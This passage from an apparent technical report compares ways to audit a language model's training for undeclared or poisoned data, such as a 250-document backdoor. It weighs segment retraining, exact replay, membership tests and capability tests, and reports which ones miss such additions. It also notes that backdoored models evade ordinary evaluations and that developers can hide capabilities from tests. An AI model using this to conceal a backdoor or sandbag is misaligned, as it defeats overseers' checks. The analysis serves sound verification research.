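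They report a response to added data for only the last of the four checks. By the rough rule from the section on retraining, the facts would make the weights move 3 to 6 percent further if they all fell in one segment, and the subject text would make them move 6 to 12 percent further. By the same rule, the computer code that caused a visible spike in GPT-2 should have made its weights move 2.5 to 5 percent further. An auditor would therefore probably flag both the facts and the subject text, provided that honest segments of the larger model differ as little from their neighbours as GPT-2's did. The 250 documents would add less than 0.02 percent, which is very unlikely to stand out.

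If the added text is spread evenly across the run, the distance grows by the same proportion everywhere and no segment stands out. Choi and colleagues include the random segments partly for this reason.

The chance that the random draw includes an affected segment follows from counting. Suppose *s* of the *m* segments contain added data and the auditor retrains *r* of them. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The auditor can choose the segments in C(*m*, *r*) ways, and C(*m* − *s*, *r*) of these avoid every affected segment. The chance of retraining at least one affected segment is therefore

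1 − C(*m* − *s*, *r*)/C(*m*, *r*).

With one affected segment, this simplifies to *r*/*m*, or 10 percent for ten segments out of 100.

| Affected segments, out of 100 | Chance that ten random segments include one | Segments to retrain for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95 |
| 2 | 19% | 78 |
| 5 | 42% | 45 |
| 10 | 67% | 25 |
| 25 | 95% | 10 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 |

*SciCheck* uses a slightly different formula, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, for *k* draws when a share *q* of the segments is false. It allows for drawing the same segment twice, so the chance of finding a false segment is a little lower. When a tenth of the segments are false, ten draws give a 65 percent chance instead of 67, and reaching a 95 percent chance takes 29 draws instead of 25.

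Both formulas assume that the developer cannot predict the draw. *SciCheck* therefore takes its random numbers from data that does not exist until the developer has committed to its checkpoints, such as the next entry in a public ledger. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks for fine-tuning, lets the auditor concentrate the draw on the stages that matter most, as long as the developer does not know which those are.

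Random sampling can also help find training that the developer left out of the transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that inspectors sample chips and look for records of the weights those chips held during training. The more chips a run used, the fewer the inspectors have to sample to find it.

### Retraining the right segment is only half the task

To detect an addition, the auditor must retrain an affected segment and recognise that its result is wrong, so the chance of detection is roughly the product of those two probabilities. If the text is spread evenly, any segment the auditor picks is affected, but each contains only a hundredth of the addition. Choi and colleagues expect that retraining a few random segments is enough when additions are spread widely, but that holds only if retraining can detect the amount in a single segment.

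The same rough rule indicates roughly how much precision is needed. Under this rule, an addition shifts the weights by a fraction of the distance they move in a segment, and that fraction lies between the added share and its square root. The smallest addition detected so far, 3.1 percent, would shift the weights by 3 to 18 percent of that distance.

| Addition | Shift, if all in one segment | Shift in each segment, if spread evenly |
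|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 0.016% to 1.3% | 0.00016% to 0.13% |
| 100 facts | 6% to 25% | 0.06% to 2.5% |
| Text on one subject | 12% to 34% | 0.12% to 3.4% |

The ranges are very wide because nobody knows how closely the effects of added documents align with those of the rest of training. To detect the two larger additions when they are spread evenly, the auditor might need the errors of honest runs to vary by no more than a percent or two, or by less than a tenth of a percent. Ordinary hardware might meet the looser limit, but the tighter one probably requires something close to exact replay.

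A tight tolerance also raises the risk of false alarms, and *OVIG* applies the same sampling formula to them. If one of 100 honest segments exceeds the tolerance, an auditor who retrains ten has a 10 percent chance of picking it. Retraining the segment again is of limited help, because the developer's checkpoint contains random variation from the developer's own run, which the auditor's repeats do not change.

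### Sampling updates instead of segments

With exact replay, the auditor detects any added document in a segment it retrains, so the chance of detection depends only on which segments it samples. Shorter segments can raise that chance considerably. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 updates, as Donaghy and colleagues did, instead of every 650, so that the run has 650 segments rather than 100. If the 250 documents are scattered over one of the original segments, they affect six or seven of the shorter ones. Retraining 65 of the 650 takes the same computation as retraining ten of the original 100, but it finds an affected segment about half the time instead of one time in ten.

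Single updates are smaller still. The system of Liu and Sharma repeats a random 1 percent of updates while training is under way. If the 250 documents fall into 250 different updates, the chance that the system repeats at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92 percent.

If the documents are instead scattered over a single segment, they fall into about 208 different updates, and the chance is still 88 percent. The repeated updates add only about 1 percent to the training computation, though the rest of the system also requires resources.

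Liu and Sharma tested additions of this kind, with the text spread evenly through the run. They report near-certain detection of every amount large enough for meaningful poisoning, and the detection rates they measured closely matched the calculated ones. The models had at most 2 billion weights. The result also depends on a sealed program that runs on the developer's machines, and they assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate this program. They asked an AI agent to forge a record that hid undeclared training data, and it had not succeeded after eight hours, but they don't present this as a full security audit.

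### Group tests on the same additions

The closest available figure for a group test on this run is an AUC of 0.539, from *Hubble*'s 8-billion-weight model and passages it saw once. If the test falsely accuses one in 1,000 honest developers, the formula from the section on suspect lists gives it about an 18 percent chance of detecting the addition with a list of exactly the 250 added documents, and about a 1 percent chance with a list of only 25 of them.

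Even a tenth of the documents in either of the two larger additions would be enough for the test, if the scores are independent and the comparison documents match. If the scores have even the 0.01 correlation considered earlier, the test would usually fail, no matter how long the list is.

The auditor might instead have a list of everything a filter removed, such as the 35 million documents filtered out of O'Brien and colleagues' main training stage. If every added document is on the list, the chance of detection would be about 23 percent for the facts and 86 percent for the subject text. For the 250 documents, it would be no higher than the false alarm rate.

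### The audits side by side

In the table, "measured" means researchers tested a comparable or larger share of a segment in a much smaller model. "Calculated" means the figure follows from the formulas and their assumptions.

| Audit | 250 documents | 100 facts | Text on one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization test on declared data | missed (measured) | missed (measured) | missed (measured) |
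| Group test, list of exactly the added documents | 18% (calculated) | nearly certain (calculated) | nearly certain (calculated) |
| Group test, list of only a tenth of them | 1% (calculated) | nearly certain (calculated) | nearly certain (calculated) |
| Group test, 35 million removed documents | 0.1% (calculated) | 23% (calculated) | 86% (calculated) |
| Noisy retraining of the one affected segment | unknown | detected (measured) | detected (measured) |
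| Noisy retraining, text spread evenly | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Exact replay of ten random segments, text in one | 10% (calculated) | 10% (calculated) | 10% (calculated) |
| Exact replay of ten random segments, text in all | certain (calculated) | certain (calculated) | certain (calculated) |
| Exact replay of 1% of updates, text at random positions | 92% (calculated) | nearly certain (calculated) | nearly certain (calculated) |

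The 10 percent figures for the facts and the subject text leave out the weight-change check. If that check flags the affected segment, the auditor retrains it anyway, and exact replay is certain to detect the addition.

The row of unknowns for noisy retraining matters most in practice, because others cannot exactly repeat most developers' training. Researchers could fill in part of it fairly cheaply by taking a public model with a few billion weights, adding harmless text amounting to about 0.1 percent of a training segment, and comparing the result with several dozen repeats trained without that text.

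Only exact replay has a good chance of detecting the 250 documents. Donaghy and colleagues give this as a reason for building a fully repeatable run. They argue that earlier checks are probabilistic and could miss a backdoor that takes only a few data points.

### When a modest chance of detection deters

A 10 percent chance of detection may be enough if the developer has much to lose. *OVIG* gives a condition for this, though it was written for companies that pay an outside provider to do post-training. Let *p* be the chance that the audit detects a violation and *η* the chance that it rejects an honest run. *R* is what the developer earns by passing the audit, *L* the penalty for failing it, and *V* the extra gain from a violation that goes unnoticed. Adding text saves no computation, so the term for saved training costs drops out. Honesty then pays better on average if

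(*p* − *η*)(*R* + *L*) > (1 − *p*)*V*.

If the chance of detection, *p*, is 10 percent and *η* is 1 percent, the developer's total loss from a failed audit, *R* + *L*, must be more than ten times the gain. If *p* is 50 percent, the loss must be slightly larger than the gain, and if *p* is 92 percent, a loss of less than a tenth of the gain is enough.

A company barred from selling its main product would lose far more than ten times what it could gain from a slightly better score in biology. A government that wants the hazardous capability for itself may be willing to accept any penalty others can impose. The formula also treats each audit separately. A developer that hides text in five models, each with a 10 percent chance of detection, has a 41 percent chance of being caught at least once.

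False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honest developers too. If *η* equals *p*, the left side of the condition is zero and no penalty is large enough. Noisy retraining could cause this. *OVIG* set a tolerance on one fine-tuning dataset and applied it to another, where it rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten segments would accuse about 10 percent of honest developers, which is also the chance of finding a single affected segment. The auditor therefore needs a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate for the whole audit before anyone sets a penalty.

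For text that gets into training by accident, only *p* matters.

### What tests of the finished model can add

The auditor can also test the finished model's knowledge, wherever in the run the text was added. If 300 million tokens on one subject gave the model a broad capability, it should answer many questions on that subject correctly. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored about 10 to 12 points higher than their filtered models when the answer options were hidden. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance moves the score by only about 1.5 points, so a 10-point gap would be clear.

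To interpret the score, the auditor needs to know how well a model of the same size trained on honestly filtered data would do, since the model may have learned some of what is tested from permitted text. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Choi and colleagues note, a developer can hide a model's capabilities from this kind of test.

The 100 facts are harder to find this way. Suppose, for illustration, that a test could cover 100,000 facts about a subject. If the auditor asks about 1,000 of them at random, on average only one question will concern an added fact. An auditor who knows which facts are dangerous can ask about them directly, which is one reason to keep a confidential list of such questions.

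Capability tests may reveal nothing about a triggered behaviour. Souly and colleagues warn that ordinary evaluations can miss backdoors. In their fine-tuning experiments, models with a backdoor did about as well on standard benchmarks as models without one. The backdoored models also behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so an evaluator who came close to the right phrase would usually get no hint of it. Souly and colleagues leave better ways of detecting and eliciting backdoors in trained models to future work.
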